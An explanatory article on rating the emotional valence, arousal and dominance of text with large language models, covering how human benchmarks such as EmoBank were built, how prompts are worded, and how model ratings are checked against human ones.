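# Rating emotion in text with large language models, and checking the ratings against human ones

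## What it means to rate the emotion in a text

To rate the emotion in a text, a rater reads a sentence, a headline or a longer passage and marks on a fixed numerical scale how unpleasant or pleasant its emotion is, how calm or excited, and in some studies how far the person feels in control. Psychologists and linguists have collected such ratings from people for decades, mostly for single words. Researchers now also get them from large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT-4o that produce text in reply to written instructions. A model's ratings are useful only if they agree with people's, so most studies of the method compare the two.

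EmoBank is a public set of 10,062 English sentences that people rated from 1 to 5. The sentence with the highest average rating for pleasantness, 4.6, is "lol Wonderful Simply Superb!" Shapouri (2025), in *Dimensional Emotion Mining in Disaster-related News Headlines*, gave this sentence to GPT-4o as an example of a very pleasant one. Shapouri then drew 300 EmoBank sentences at random, sent them to the model one at a time, and had it rate each with a single number from 1 to 9. For pleasantness, the model's ratings had a Pearson correlation of about .76 with the average human ratings. A Pearson correlation reaches 1 when two sets of numbers fall exactly on a rising straight line, and the different rating scales don't affect it. For excitement, the correlation was about .51, which Shapouri judged too low for the model to replace human raters.

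A correlation over 300 sentences can hide large disagreements about individual texts. In *REGARD* (2026), people and two language models rated the same 300 passages, all written by language models. For a passage about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan, the mean human rating for pleasantness was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two models averaged 0.90. The researchers attributed the gap to the passage's diplomatic framing, behind which the human raters perceived ambivalence. They chose this passage because the disagreement was large, so it is not typical.

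### Valence, arousal and dominance

Valence is how unpleasant or pleasant an emotion is, arousal is how calm or excited it is, and dominance is how much in control the person feels. The table gives the words Buechel and Hahn (2017) used in *EmoBank* to explain the ends of each scale to their raters, and the sentences Shapouri found at the extremes of the finished dataset.

| Dimension | Low end | High end | Lowest-rated sentence | Highest-rated sentence |
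|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | unhappy, annoyed, melancholic, bored | happy, satisfied, hopeful | a two-word obscenity (1.2) | "lol Wonderful Simply Superb!" (4.6) |
| Arousal | relaxed, sluggish, sleepy | excited, frenzied, jittery | "I was feeling calm and private that night." (1.8) | "My God, yes, yes, yes!" (4.4) |
| Dominance | controlled, guided, awed | in control, influential, autonomous | "I shivered as I walked past the pale man's blank eyes …" | "NO" |

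The middle of a scale stands for an ordinary state. Buechel and Hahn told raters judging a writer's feelings to give a 3 on every scale if the writer seemed to feel as usual, as when walking down the street. They reserved low arousal for someone who is specifically relaxed, "like in the bathtub". A flat, factual sentence should therefore get a 3 for arousal, though it is easy to give it a 1 by mistake.

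The dimensions are separate in principle, but very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to have higher arousal than neutral ones, though there are many exceptions. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (Martínez, Molero and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-4o's ratings of some 63,000 English phrases on a scale from 1 to 9. The model rated "summer vacation" almost 9 for valence but below 4 for arousal. It gave several sexual phrases middling valence and arousal close to the maximum.

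Researchers define arousal in different ways. Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens (2026), in *The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited*, describe it as running from passive to active, which is close to the calm-to-excited scale. In *Between Eagle and Dragon*, a study of how South Korean newspapers write about the United States and China, the prompt for the model defined arousal as emotional intensity, from minimal to high activation. A letter full of quiet despair should score high on intensity because the emotion is strong, but low on a calm-to-excited scale because it is subdued. Two studies can therefore give the same text different arousal ratings because they define the term differently, even if they use the same model.

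### Scales and labels

The main alternative to rating on scales is choosing from a list of named emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman's list has six: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. GoEmotions, a set of 58,011 Reddit comments, uses 27 emotions and a neutral option. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same four models both kinds of task in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. The models had to return every label that applied to a Reddit comment, and three numbers between 1 and 5 for an EmoBank sentence.

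Labels preserve distinctions that are lost when a rater records only valence and arousal. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and excited, so they get nearly the same ratings on those two scales. Adding a dominance scale helps to distinguish them, because an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one. But Buechel and Hahn point out that studies use incompatible lists of labels, which makes their results hard to compare, and that psychologists have never agreed on which emotions are fundamental. Two studies' valence ratings remain comparable even if only one of the studies recorded dominance.

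Buechel and Hahn also tested how much information about the emotion labels the three scales preserve. Part of EmoBank consists of news headlines that earlier raters had scored from 0 to 100 on each of Ekman's six emotions. For each emotion, they trained a simple program to predict a headline's score from the scores of headlines with similar valence, arousal and dominance. The predictions correlated with the human scores at .78 for joy and .74 for sadness, above the agreement among the human raters (.60 and .68). The correlations fell below human agreement for disgust (.36 against .45) and surprise (.17 against .36), and the three scales capture little of what makes a headline surprising.

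### Where the dimensions and the picture scale come from

The dimensional view grew out of research on the meaning of words. Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate concepts on scales between opposite adjectives, a method they called the semantic differential, and found that evaluation, activity and potency accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. In a 1974 book about how places affect people, Albert Mehrabian and James Russell proposed pleasure, arousal and dominance as the corresponding dimensions of feeling.

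Most psychologists of the time counted between six and twelve independent emotional factors, such as sadness, anxiety and elation. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued for two dimensions, with emotions arranged around them in a circle: pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, displeasure, depression, sleepiness and relaxation. In one test, 36 students placed these eight categories around a circle so that opposites faced each other, and ten produced exactly the order he had predicted. The students also sorted 28 emotion words into the categories. The same word often went into neighbouring categories, which Russell took as a sign that emotion words have fuzzy boundaries. He was less enthusiastic about additional dimensions, which he thought concerned beliefs about what causes an emotion or follows from it. Some datasets leave out one such dimension, dominance.

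Most human ratings of this kind use the Self-Assessment Manikin, or SAM, a picture scale that Peter Lang introduced in 1980. It has one row of cartoon figures each for valence, arousal and dominance, and the rater picks one figure per row. In the nine-point version used in *Emotional Valence, Arousal, and Threat Ratings of 160 Chinese Words among Adolescents*, the valence row runs from a frowning figure to a smiling one, the arousal row from a sleepy figure to a wide-eyed one, and the dominance row from a tiny figure to a large one. In *Measuring emotion*, Bradley and Lang (1994) compared SAM with Mehrabian and Russell's questionnaire, which needs 18 ratings instead of three. In ratings of a series of pictures, the two methods agreed closely on pleasure (valence) and arousal and less well on dominance.

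For EmoBank, Buechel and Hahn cut SAM to five points to make the choice easier for online workers. They asked the workers to use the whole scale and to work quickly rather than dwell on single sentences. They also had to specify whose emotion to rate, since the same sentence can get different ratings for the writer's emotion and a reader's.

### Why people are costly, and what came before language models

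Researchers want emotion ratings for different purposes. Experimental psychologists choose words and phrases of known valence as test material, and political scientists track the tone of news coverage. Shapouri wanted to know whether headlines about natural disasters read as more unpleasant than headlines about industrial accidents and crashes, which meant rating several thousand headlines.

Trained raters are slow. For *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (2026), four psychology graduates each trained for 30 hours. They then annotated every recorded therapy session for valence and afterwards for arousal, turning a mouse wheel as the video played. Online workers are much cheaper. Buechel and Hahn paid $1,578 for EmoBank, which has 30 ratings for each of about 10,500 sentences, or about half a cent per rating. Inoshita and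 colleagues report a cost of about $400 for 640,000 model responses, although two of their four models ran on university computers. For a few thousand English sentences, using models instead of online workers saves some money, but not a dramatic amount. The saving matters more for very large collections, or where each new batch of texts would mean recruiting raters again.

People looked for substitutes for human raters long before language models were good enough. The simplest is a list of words with a mean human rating for each. A program looks up the words of a text and averages their scores. The best-known list for English, by Warriner and colleagues, has nearly 14,000 words. According to *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales*, it draws on 1,827 raters, with at least 15 ratings per word. The newer NRC-VAD list, used in *Valence-Arousal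 Subspace in LLMs* (2026), covers 44,728 words. Averaging doesn't account for how words combine. "Throw up" has little to do with "throw" or "up", and a negation can reverse the meaning of a pleasant word.

A later approach is to train a model on the human ratings so that it can predict new ones. Hollis and colleagues did this in 2017 with word vectors, strings of numbers that represent a word by the contexts in which it occurs. Their predictions correlated about .8 with human ratings and could be extended to 78,286 words. Others then fine-tuned neural networks, which means they took networks already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on human-rated words or sentences. Fine-tuned models do very well on material like their training data. Martínez and colleagues compared several of them with GPT-4o, which they gave only instructions. On Warriner's valence ratings, the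 best fine-tuned model, which had been trained on those same ratings, reached a correlation of .97 and GPT-4o reached .90. On a separate set of human ratings, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, at .93 against .91. Some of the fine-tuned model's lead evidently came from familiarity with one group of raters. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, since its training text could well include published word lists.

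Fine-tuning has not become obsolete. In *Beyond Text* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama model rated the valence of dialogue better than GPT-5-mini working from instructions, with a concordance correlation of .78 against .67. (That measure, unlike Pearson's, also drops when the averages or the spread of the two sets of ratings differ.)

### What changes when a model takes instructions

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers then train it to follow instructions. When a prompt contains a description of a scale, a sentence and a request for a number, the model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and the most probable number normally becomes the rating.

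With a large language model, the user no longer needs a set of human ratings before starting. Changing the scale, or switching from the writer's emotion to the reader's, takes a new sentence in the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model would need new training data. The prompt can even reuse instructions from human studies. *Machine individuality* (2026) adapted the text given to human raters, including an arousal scale that runs backwards, from 1 for excited to 9 for calm. The cartoons of SAM have to be put into words. *EmoLASP* (2026) describes each point on the scale, so a valence of 2 becomes "mostly negative, low pleasure".

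The wording of the prompt is part of the measuring instrument and can greatly affect the ratings. In *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor*, a study of words specific to Singapore English, GPT-4's valence ratings correlated with human ratings at .42 under a general prompt and .78 under a more specific one.

### The same order and the same numbers

Ordering texts as people do and giving the same numbers are separate abilities, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose people give three sentences mean valence ratings of 2, 3 and 4. A model that returns 3.5, 4 and 4.5 correlates perfectly with the human ratings but is off by a full point on average. A model that returns 3 every time does not distinguish the sentences, yet its average error is smaller, at two thirds of a point. Buechel and Hahn (2017), in *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts*, warned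 that predictions can correlate well with human ratings and still be far off, for example when they cover a much narrower range.

Among the four models that Inoshita and colleagues ran on EmoBank, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had the smallest average error over the three dimensions, 0.41 points against 0.51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. For valence, however, its ratings correlated with the human means at only .49, compared with .67 for GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen3-8B kept its ratings close to the middle of the scale, with about half the spread of the human ones, so it avoided large mistakes but did not distinguish the sentences well. Martínez and colleagues found that GPT-4o used the ends of the scale more than people did when rating the concreteness of phrases (how tangible their meaning is). Its valence and arousal ratings of single words were also distributed differently from human ones.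 Martínez and colleagues suggest that for some purposes researchers should use the rank order of GPT-4o's ratings instead of the raw values.

How much this matters depends on the use. Picking the hundred most pleasant sentences in a collection requires only the right order, while adding model-rated sentences to a human-rated set requires the numbers to match as well. Shapouri's comparison of headlines falls in between. GPT-4o rated headlines about accidents as slightly less unpleasant than those about natural disasters, by between 0.14 and 0.25 points on the nine-point scale. A constant error would cancel out, because the same model rated both groups, but a slightly larger error for one group than for the other could produce a difference this small.

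## How human benchmarks such as EmoBank were made

EmoBank's rating for each sentence is the average of about five quick judgments by online workers. A model scores well by reproducing those averages, so what a good score means depends on which sentences the workers saw, what their instructions were and how carefully they worked.

### The sentences

When Buechel and Hahn started building EmoBank, the sets of English text with ratings for valence and arousal were small. One had 120 sentences, and another had 2,895 Facebook posts that only two people had rated. Other emotion data came mostly from social media and reviews. Buechel and Hahn wanted general English, so they took most of their sentences from blogs, essays, fiction, letters, newspapers and travel guides in a part of the American National Corpus that linguists had already annotated for other purposes. The rest are 1,192 news headlines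 from a 2007 competition for emotion-detecting software. Fiction is the largest group, with 2,753 sentences, and travel guides are the smallest, with 919.

Buechel and Hahn left movie reviews out of EmoBank because of a pilot study in which people rated 40 sentences of general English and 40 excerpts from reviews. The average valence ratings of the reviews had two peaks, one pleasant and one unpleasant, perhaps because the website they came from sorts films into "fresh" and "rotten". The ratings of general English had a single peak around neutral. Large sets of rated words and sentences usually have this shape, and Buechel and Hahn considered it more representative of the language. This choice also meant that most EmoBank sentences would carry little emotion.

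### From the workers' answers to one number

Buechel and Hahn recruited workers in the UK, the US, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw ten sentences at a time. Five workers rated each sentence for the writer's emotion and five for a reader's, on three five-point scales. The ratings, 30 per sentence, cost $1,578 in total.

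To catch careless workers, Buechel and Hahn mixed in control questions. They picked strongly emotional sentences using a program that looks up the emotional value of words, and three students trained in linguistics decided which ratings of those sentences were acceptable. CrowdFlower used the workers' answers to exclude unreliable ones. This also tends to raise agreement among the remaining workers, since it can exclude attentive workers who read an emotional sentence differently from the students.

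The control questions did not catch every dishonest worker. In both tasks, about 10% of the answers were (1, 1, 1), which a worker can produce by clicking the leftmost figure in every row. Taken literally, this answer describes someone completely unhappy, completely calm and completely powerless. Buechel and Hahn thought this combination psychologically improbable, attributed most of these answers to fraud and deleted all of them. They accepted losing a few honest answers. Those answers were probably about sentences expressing exhausted hopelessness, for which (1, 1, 1) is a reasonable choice, so EmoBank may rate such sentences slightly too high on all three scales.

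They then averaged the remaining ratings of each sentence that had at least two, which reduced the set from 10,548 sentences to 10,062. Some averages therefore come from only two or three people. Even with all five, a single worker who picks 4 instead of 3 moves the average by 0.2. Inoshita and colleagues count five to seven raters per sentence, which doesn't match the five in the original description. Buechel and Hahn published the individual ratings in May 2022, so anyone can check.

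### Reader and writer perspective

Buechel and Hahn illustrate the two perspectives with the headline "Italy defeats France in World Cup Final". The journalist who wrote it probably felt little, while Italian and French readers are likely to have strong and opposite feelings. The perspectives can also differ when someone makes a threat. The speaker may be angry, or may sound friendly, while the listener is afraid. The threat example is from *Modeling Emotion across Languages, Label Formats, and Linguistic Levels* (Büchel, 2022), the doctoral thesis of EmoBank's first author, who spells the name differently there.

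For the writer's perspective, workers judged how the author felt while writing the sentence. They had only the words to go on, since nobody asked the authors, as a few other studies have done. The instructions gave them some rules of thumb:

- Sentences in the past tense or the third person tend to express rather neutral feelings.
- Capital letters, exclamation marks and swearing often indicate high arousal.
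- Commands indicate high dominance.

For the reader's perspective, workers had to imagine how people would react on average and ignore their own opinions and experiences as far as they could. An Italian fan who followed the instructions would have had to set aside the joy of winning. Buechel and Hahn worded the instructions this way to have a more objective basis for excluding untrustworthy workers, since a guess about other people can be wrong in a way that a worker's own feeling can't. EmoBank's reader ratings are therefore predictions of a typical reaction, not reports of the workers' own feelings.

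Inoshita and colleagues had four models rate EmoBank sentences from the reader's perspective, which their prompt explained as how the text "makes you feel as a reader". EmoBank's workers answered a different question, which users of the dataset can easily overlook. The difference probably matters little for a travel guide, but it could matter for a sentence that readers react to differently.

### How far the raters agreed

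Buechel and Hahn compared each worker's ratings with the finished EmoBank averages, then averaged the results over all workers. The table gives the Pearson correlation (r) and the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in scale points between a worker's rating and the EmoBank average.

| Perspective and measure | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, r | .738 | .595 | .570 |
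| Writer, r | .698 | .578 | .540 |
| Reader, mean absolute error | 0.349 | 0.441 | 0.367 |
| Writer, mean absolute error | 0.300 | 0.388 | 0.316 |

Including each worker's own rating in the average inflates the correlations. Suppose all workers' ratings have the same variance, and the ratings of any two workers correlate at ρ. With five workers, one worker's ratings then correlate with the average of all five at √((1 + 4ρ)/5). Even if the workers' ratings are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), this gives .45.

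The same formula allows a rough correction. For valence, a correlation of .738 corresponds to a ρ of about .43. One worker's correlation with the average of the other four is then ρ/√((1 + 3ρ)/4), or about .57. The same calculation lowers arousal from .595 to about .31 and dominance from .570 to about .26. These are estimates, since not every sentence kept five ratings. They suggest that a single worker's ratings predicted the others' moderately well for valence and poorly for arousal and dominance.

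It is unclear whether the published figures compare each rater with an average that includes that rater's own score. Büchel's thesis describes the method as "leave-one-out", which means comparing each rater with the average of the others and would need no correction. But the 2017 description and its formula for the error of a sentence both use the average of all raters. In the pilot study, Buechel and Hahn did leave each rater's own score out. The correlations for general English, averaged over the three dimensions, were .43 for the writer's perspective and .36 for the reader's, well below the .605 and .634 they reported for EmoBank. The pilot used nine-point scales and different workers, so this is only weak evidence of how much the EmoBank figures are inflated.

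Buechel and Hahn concluded from EmoBank that the reader's perspective is better to annotate than the writer's. Annotators' ratings correlated more strongly from that perspective, though the difference was statistically significant only for valence. The errors were also larger, but Buechel and Hahn attributed this to reader ratings lying further from the neutral 3, since annotators who all stay close to 3 have little room to disagree. They tested this sentence by sentence and found that the more the two perspectives differed in distance from neutral, the more they differed in error (r = .718). Where the distance was the same, the errors were on average the same too.

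In the pilot, the writer's perspective had instead produced the more emotional ratings, and on movie reviews also the better agreement. Between the two studies, Buechel and Hahn changed the reader question, which in the pilot had asked how the participants themselves felt, and added the rules of thumb for the writer's perspective. A worker who applies the rule about the past tense and the third person will give a 3 to much of the fiction and news in EmoBank, which may be why the writer ratings ended up closer to neutral. It is hard to say from these two studies that either perspective is better in general.

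### Most sentences are close to neutral

EmoBank's average ratings cover only part of the five-point scale. Even in the 2,000 sentences that Inoshita and colleagues selected to cover the range of valence, the standard deviation of the human ratings (their typical distance from the average) was only 0.48 to 0.68 points, depending on the dimension. The full set probably varies less because neutral sentences are more common in it.

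In the headlines, a strong emotion moves the average valence rating only a little. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026) matched EmoBank's valence ratings with the headlines' earlier scores for Ekman's six emotions. It counted an emotion as present if a headline scored at least 50 out of 100 for it.

| Emotion present | Headlines | Average valence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 144 | 3.38 |
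| Surprise | 49 | 3.02 |
| Fear | 114 | 2.46 |
| Anger | 38 | 2.42 |
| Disgust | 19 | 2.38 |
| Sadness | 139 | 2.26 |

Headlines that earlier raters found clearly joyful are rated, on average, less than a fifth of the way from neutral to the top of the scale. Sad headlines are further from neutral, but still closer to it than to the bottom.

Some individual sentences are rated further from neutral. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (Kim and Khalid, 2026) gives three examples of strongly emotional EmoBank sentences, with valence converted to a scale from −1 to +1. The headline "Outdated baby food found on shelves" is rated −0.56, "Canadian breakthrough offers hope on autism" is rated +0.44, and a sentence telling people to have fun is rated +0.50. These are about 1.9, 3.9 and 4.0 on the original scale.

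The range is narrow partly because most ordinary prose expresses little emotion and the instructions defined 3 as how someone feels on an ordinary day. Averaging pulls the ratings further towards the middle, because a sentence can only average 5 if every worker chooses 5. The pilot produced similar results on a nine-point scale, where the averages for general English lay only 0.63 to 0.75 points from the neutral midpoint of 5.

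Buechel and Hahn considered too narrow a distribution a disadvantage for training data. Kim and Khalid found some evidence of this when they trained a Llama model to write replies with a requested valence. When the requested values were distributed as in EmoBank, the valence of the replies changed by only 0.26 points for each point requested. Spreading the requests evenly over the scale raised this to 0.33, still well short of the one point that would match the requests exactly. The shortage of strong emotion in EmoBank therefore explains part of the shortfall, but Kim and Khalid attribute the larger remaining part mainly to the model rarely producing strongly emotional replies.

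EmoBank mostly tests whether a model can tell mildly pleasant sentences from neutral and mildly unpleasant ones, because it has few sentences near the ends of the scale. Results also depend on the choice of sample, since a random sample contains more neutral sentences than a selected one like that of Inoshita and colleagues. Buechel and Hahn published a standard division into training and test sentences in December 2019, and recommend using it so that results are comparable.

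### What an average hides

The 49 headlines marked with surprise have an average valence of 3.015, almost exactly neutral. Individual headlines may still be pleasant or unpleasant, because surprises can be good or bad. Öhman and Mohammad measured how well each emotion separates headlines by valence, from 0 for no information to 1 for perfect separation. Joy scored .843 and surprise .220, so whether a headline is surprising is a poor guide to whether it is pleasant.

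The same thing can happen within a single sentence. Five ratings of 3 have an average of 3, and so do ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, but the workers see no emotion in the first case and disagree widely in the second. The football headline would probably produce the second pattern if Italians and French people rated their own feelings. A model that rates both sentences 3 gets a perfect score on both.

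One person can also see opposite emotions in the same text. Öhman and Mohammad's example is "I'm furious about the delay, but thrilled we made it home". In GoEmotions, the set of labelled Reddit comments, they found that 16.3% of the ratings with more than one emotion combined a positive emotion with a negative one. On a valence scale, a rater who finds a sentence both sad and joyful has to choose one side or settle on the middle, where the rating looks the same as one for a neutral sentence. EmoBank's instructions discouraged middle ratings in such cases and told workers to rate the most likely interpretation.

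Büchel suggests treating the average rating as an estimate of the average across all possible raters. More raters improve the estimate, and having only five limits how closely any model can match it. For sentences like the football headline, Büchel argues that a single average is the wrong target and that researchers should consider predicting the distribution of ratings. EmoBank's individual ratings make this possible, at least roughly. Inoshita and colleagues used them to sort sentences by how much the workers disagreed.

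### Other standards in use

The 120 sentences mentioned above are the *Affective Norms for English Text*, or ANET, which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published in 2007. They designed the sentences to reliably evoke particular feelings in psychology experiments. ANET is therefore less like everyday text than EmoBank is, and 120 sentences are a small sample for comparing models with similar scores.

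SemEval-2018 *Affect in Tweets*, from another competition, contains tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish. Öhman and Mohammad found 6,563 tweets in it that have both a valence score and labels from a list of eleven emotions. The valence scores come from best-worst scaling. Raters see a few texts at a time, typically four, and pick the most pleasant and the least pleasant. A formula converts these choices into scores, here from 0 to 1. People find it easier to compare texts than to give numbers, and repeated measurements agree closely. But each score is relative to the other tweets, so 0.5 does not necessarily mean neutral. Büchel also reports evidence that best-worst scaling and rating scales differ systematically. If a model rates the tweets from 1 to 9, comparing their order with the order in these scores is a fairer test than comparing the numbers.

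The competition also sorted the tweets into classes from very negative to very positive, with one class for "neutral or mixed". Among tweets with both positive and negative emotion labels, 38.2% fell into this class, compared with 16.4% of the others. Like a rating of 3 in EmoBank, this class covers both tweets without emotion and tweets with conflicting emotions.

Word norms are ratings of single words. The best known is *Affective Norms for English Words* (ANEW), a list of about a thousand words that Bradley and Lang published in 1999. EmoBank's instructions are adapted from ANEW's. Other researchers later added ratings for five named emotions to ANEW, and *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) used ANEW words to test language models. The list by Warriner and colleagues is more than ten times as long as ANEW, and its averages are steadier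 than EmoBank's because more people rated each item. The first version of the NRC VAD list had 20,000 words, rated by best-worst scaling. The second version, which *EmoLASP* cites, has more than 55,000 English terms.

On the nine-point scale of the word norms, "sunshine" has a valence of 8.1 and "terrorism" 1.6. "Nuclear" is close to neutral in valence, at 4.3, but has an arousal of 7.3. A word on its own has no writer, so the distinction between the writer's and reader's perspectives mostly disappears, and raters report how the word makes them feel. This can differ from what they associate with it, as in Büchel's example of "chocolate", which people may connect with joy without feeling happier when they read it.

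Ratings of single words are also a weak guide to how people judge the same words in sentences. Öhman and Mohammad had students judge 50 words as positive, negative, both or neither, first alone and later in two different sentences. The judgment changed in 56.8% of cases. It changed in 19.9% of cases for four control words, placed in sentences meant to preserve their usual feeling, so part of the change is ordinary inconsistency. The researchers had picked most of the words because they expected context to matter, so the effect on an average English word is probably smaller. Students judged words as both positive and negative in 23.2% of cases when they saw them alone, and in 8.9% when they saw them in a sentence.

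## How a model is prompted to give ratings

The prompt has to specify whose emotion to rate, what each scale measures, what its numbers mean and what form the answer should take, because a language model has only the prompt to go on, without the cartoon figures that human raters can choose from. Published prompts differ on all of these points.

### A complete prompt

The prompt below asks for valence and arousal on EmoBank's scale from 1 to 5. It is a few-shot prompt because it includes a few rated examples. Without them it would be zero-shot. A program replaces {text} with each new sentence and sends the whole prompt again. The example sentences and their ratings are made up. In real use, both should come from a set of sentences rated by people.

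```
Judge the emotion that the sentence at the end would evoke in a
typical reader. Ignore what its writer may have felt.

Valence: how unpleasant or pleasant the emotion is.
1 = very unpleasant, 3 = neither, 5 = very pleasant.

Arousal is how calm or excited the emotion is. On its scale, 1 means very relaxed or sleepy, 3 means as on an ordinary day, and 5 means very excited or agitated.

Examples of average ratings by several people:
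"Three hikers are still missing after the storm."
   {"valence": 2.1, "arousal": 3.5}
"We slept in the garden all afternoon."
   {"valence": 3.6, "arousal": 2.2}
"We won, I can't stop shaking!"
   {"valence": 4.1, "arousal": 4.0}
"The house had stood empty since her funeral."
   {"valence": 2.0, "arousal": 2.6}
"The museum opens at ten and closes at five."
   {"valence": 3.0, "arousal": 3.0}

Use one decimal place. Answer only with a JSON object in the
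format of the examples.

Sentence: "{text}"
```

The first two lines of the prompt set the perspective. EmoBank's workers had to predict how people react on average, so the model rates a typical reader's emotion. To get ratings of the writer's emotion instead, the user would rewrite these lines and take the examples from writer ratings.

The definitions describe the middle of each scale as well as its ends. Most EmoBank sentences lie near the middle, so a model that uses the 3 incorrectly will misrate most of them. Without the words "as on an ordinary day", a model could reasonably give the sentence about the museum's opening hours a 1 for arousal.

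The examples cover every combination of pleasant or unpleasant with calm or excited, plus a neutral sentence. If all the unpleasant examples were agitated and all the pleasant ones calm, the model could treat arousal as the reverse of valence. None of the example ratings is a 1 or a 5, because EmoBank's averages never reach the ends of the scale.

JSON is a common text format for named values. A program can read a JSON answer directly, without searching a sentence for the numbers.

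### How published prompts differ

Inoshita and colleagues include no rated examples in their EmoBank prompt. They define each dimension by its two ends, such as "calm to excited", set 3.0 as neutral, and ask for three numbers in JSON, rated from the reader's perspective. They also include a sample answer, with the values 3.2, 2.5 and 3.8, to show the format. These values don't rate any actual sentence, but they could still pull the model's ratings towards them. A user can test for this by changing the sample values and having the model rate the same sentences again.

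Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o about one dimension at a time, on a scale from 1 to 9. For valence, they asked how reading an expression "makes a person feel". They gave three examples of words that would get a 1, including "wreck", and three that would get a 9: "vacation", "fantastic" and "laugh". For arousal, the examples were "grain", "dull" and "rest" at the calm end and "gun", "lover" and "thrill" at the excited end. Both prompts end with two requests to answer with only a number.

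They arrived at this form by trial and error while rating how concrete phrases are. They thought the human raters' instructions, at 363 words, were too long to send with every phrase. They also tried showing the model two phrases and asking which was more concrete. The short prompt worked best, and including examples at each end of the scale slightly raised its correlation with human ratings. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), like *Machine individuality*, stayed closer to the human instructions and added only a request to answer with the number.

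The end points of a rating scale can be worded in a way that doesn't fit what is being rated. *EmoLLMs* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample EmoBank prompt that uses one scale for valence, arousal and dominance, from 1 for "most negative" to 5 for "most positive". These labels fit only valence. A model that applied them literally to arousal would rate quiet contentment above panic, the reverse of what people do. GPT-4's arousal ratings correlated much less with human ratings than its valence ratings did (.364 against .723). The wording is probably not the main reason, since Inoshita and colleagues found a similar gap in models given suitable end points.

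A prompt can ask for valence and arousal together or separately. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, compared the two approaches for a competition in which programs had to predict how American service workers had rated their own feelings. The workers had written short essays or lists of feeling words, and had rated their valence from 0 to 4 and their arousal from 0 to 2. With 15 rated examples in the prompt, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B reached a correlation of .368 for arousal with separate prompts and .292 with a joint prompt. Valence correlated about equally well either way (.640 and .643), and its average error was smaller with the joint prompt. Separate prompts may be justified for arousal despite doubling the number of requests, though this result comes from one model and one kind of text.

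### Malformed and refused answers

Models sometimes add a comment, leave out a value, use a number outside the scale or decline to rate an offensive text. The program that sends the prompts needs a rule for each case.

小野 (Ono), 持田 (Mochida) and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 rate EmoBank sentences in JSON for *ユーザ感情に整合するLLM応答方針の設計に向けて*, a Japanese paper on matching a chatbot's replies to its users' emotions. Their program first tried to read the whole answer as JSON. If that failed, it looked for a fragment of JSON containing the word "valence", and then for text of the form "V=…, A=…, D=…". If it still found nothing, it left the sentence out of the correlation. It moved any value outside the scale to the nearest end, so a 5.4 would become a 5.

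Moving an out-of-range rating to the nearest end of the scale is harmless for a 5.1 but can hide a serious error. A model that answers 7 has probably switched to a nine-point scale, on which 7 means moderately pleasant, and the correction changes its answer to the most pleasant rating possible.

Leaving out failed answers can also distort a comparison. If a model refuses mainly violent or sexual texts, the remaining sentences cover a narrower range, which usually lowers the correlation. Two models that refuse different sentences are also scored on different material. Filling the gaps with a neutral 3 would be worse, because 3 is close to the human average for most EmoBank sentences and a model with many refusals would look accurate. It is better to repeat the request, record a missing value if that fails, report how many values are missing, and compare models only on sentences that all of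 them rated.

In *Refashioning Emotion Recognition Modeling*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues repeated a request when the model returned an emotion label that was not on their list, such as "Embarrassed". They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, to the maximum and asked up to five times. If no answer was valid, they counted the sentence as an error. This method suits labels better than ratings, because a high temperature makes unusual ratings more likely as well as valid ones.

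To save money, Zhang and colleagues also put up to 100 sentences into one prompt. They marked the beginning and end of each with asterisks, since models could otherwise treat several sentences as one paragraph and return a single label. A sentence's rating can also depend on its neighbours in the batch. When Zhang and colleagues wanted labels for lines of dialogue without their context, they went back to one sentence per prompt. Martínez and colleagues sent every phrase separately and found no difference between presenting the list in random order and presenting it from abstract to concrete.

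### What examples can teach, and how they can mislead

A rated example can correct a misunderstanding of the scale. A model could easily miss that the arousal scale in *Machine individuality* runs backwards, and an example of a low-arousal word rated 8 would make this clear. But when Martínez and colleagues reversed their valence scale to run from 9 to 1, the correlations with human ratings fell by only .01 to .02.

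Examples also show the model how people spread their ratings, which definitions hardly convey. A few EmoBank examples can show that a clearly joyful headline gets about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which the scale itself doesn't imply. Examples taken only from the ends of the scale can mislead the model about this spread. Martínez and colleagues told GPT-4o that "vacation" would get a 9, although its mean human rating is about 8.5. This is close enough for single words, whose average ratings reach far towards the ends of the scale. On EmoBank, where the highest valence rating is 4.6, examples rated 1 and 5 would encourage the model to use parts of the scale that people's averages never reach. GPT-4o did give more extreme concreteness ratings than people, but Martínez and colleagues did not test whether the examples caused this.

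Models can rate emotion too strongly even when the prompt includes examples from the whole scale. In preliminary tests, Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that their model leaned towards strong ratings, so they added an instruction to choose the weakest value that the text supports.

The examples in a prompt should never come from the test sentences. With five fixed examples and a thousand test sentences, the damage is small, because the prompt reveals only five of the human ratings. It is much greater if a program picks the most similar example for each text and its search includes the test sentences, because the closest match is then the text itself, along with its human rating. EmoBank's standard split prevents this as long as all the examples come from the training part.

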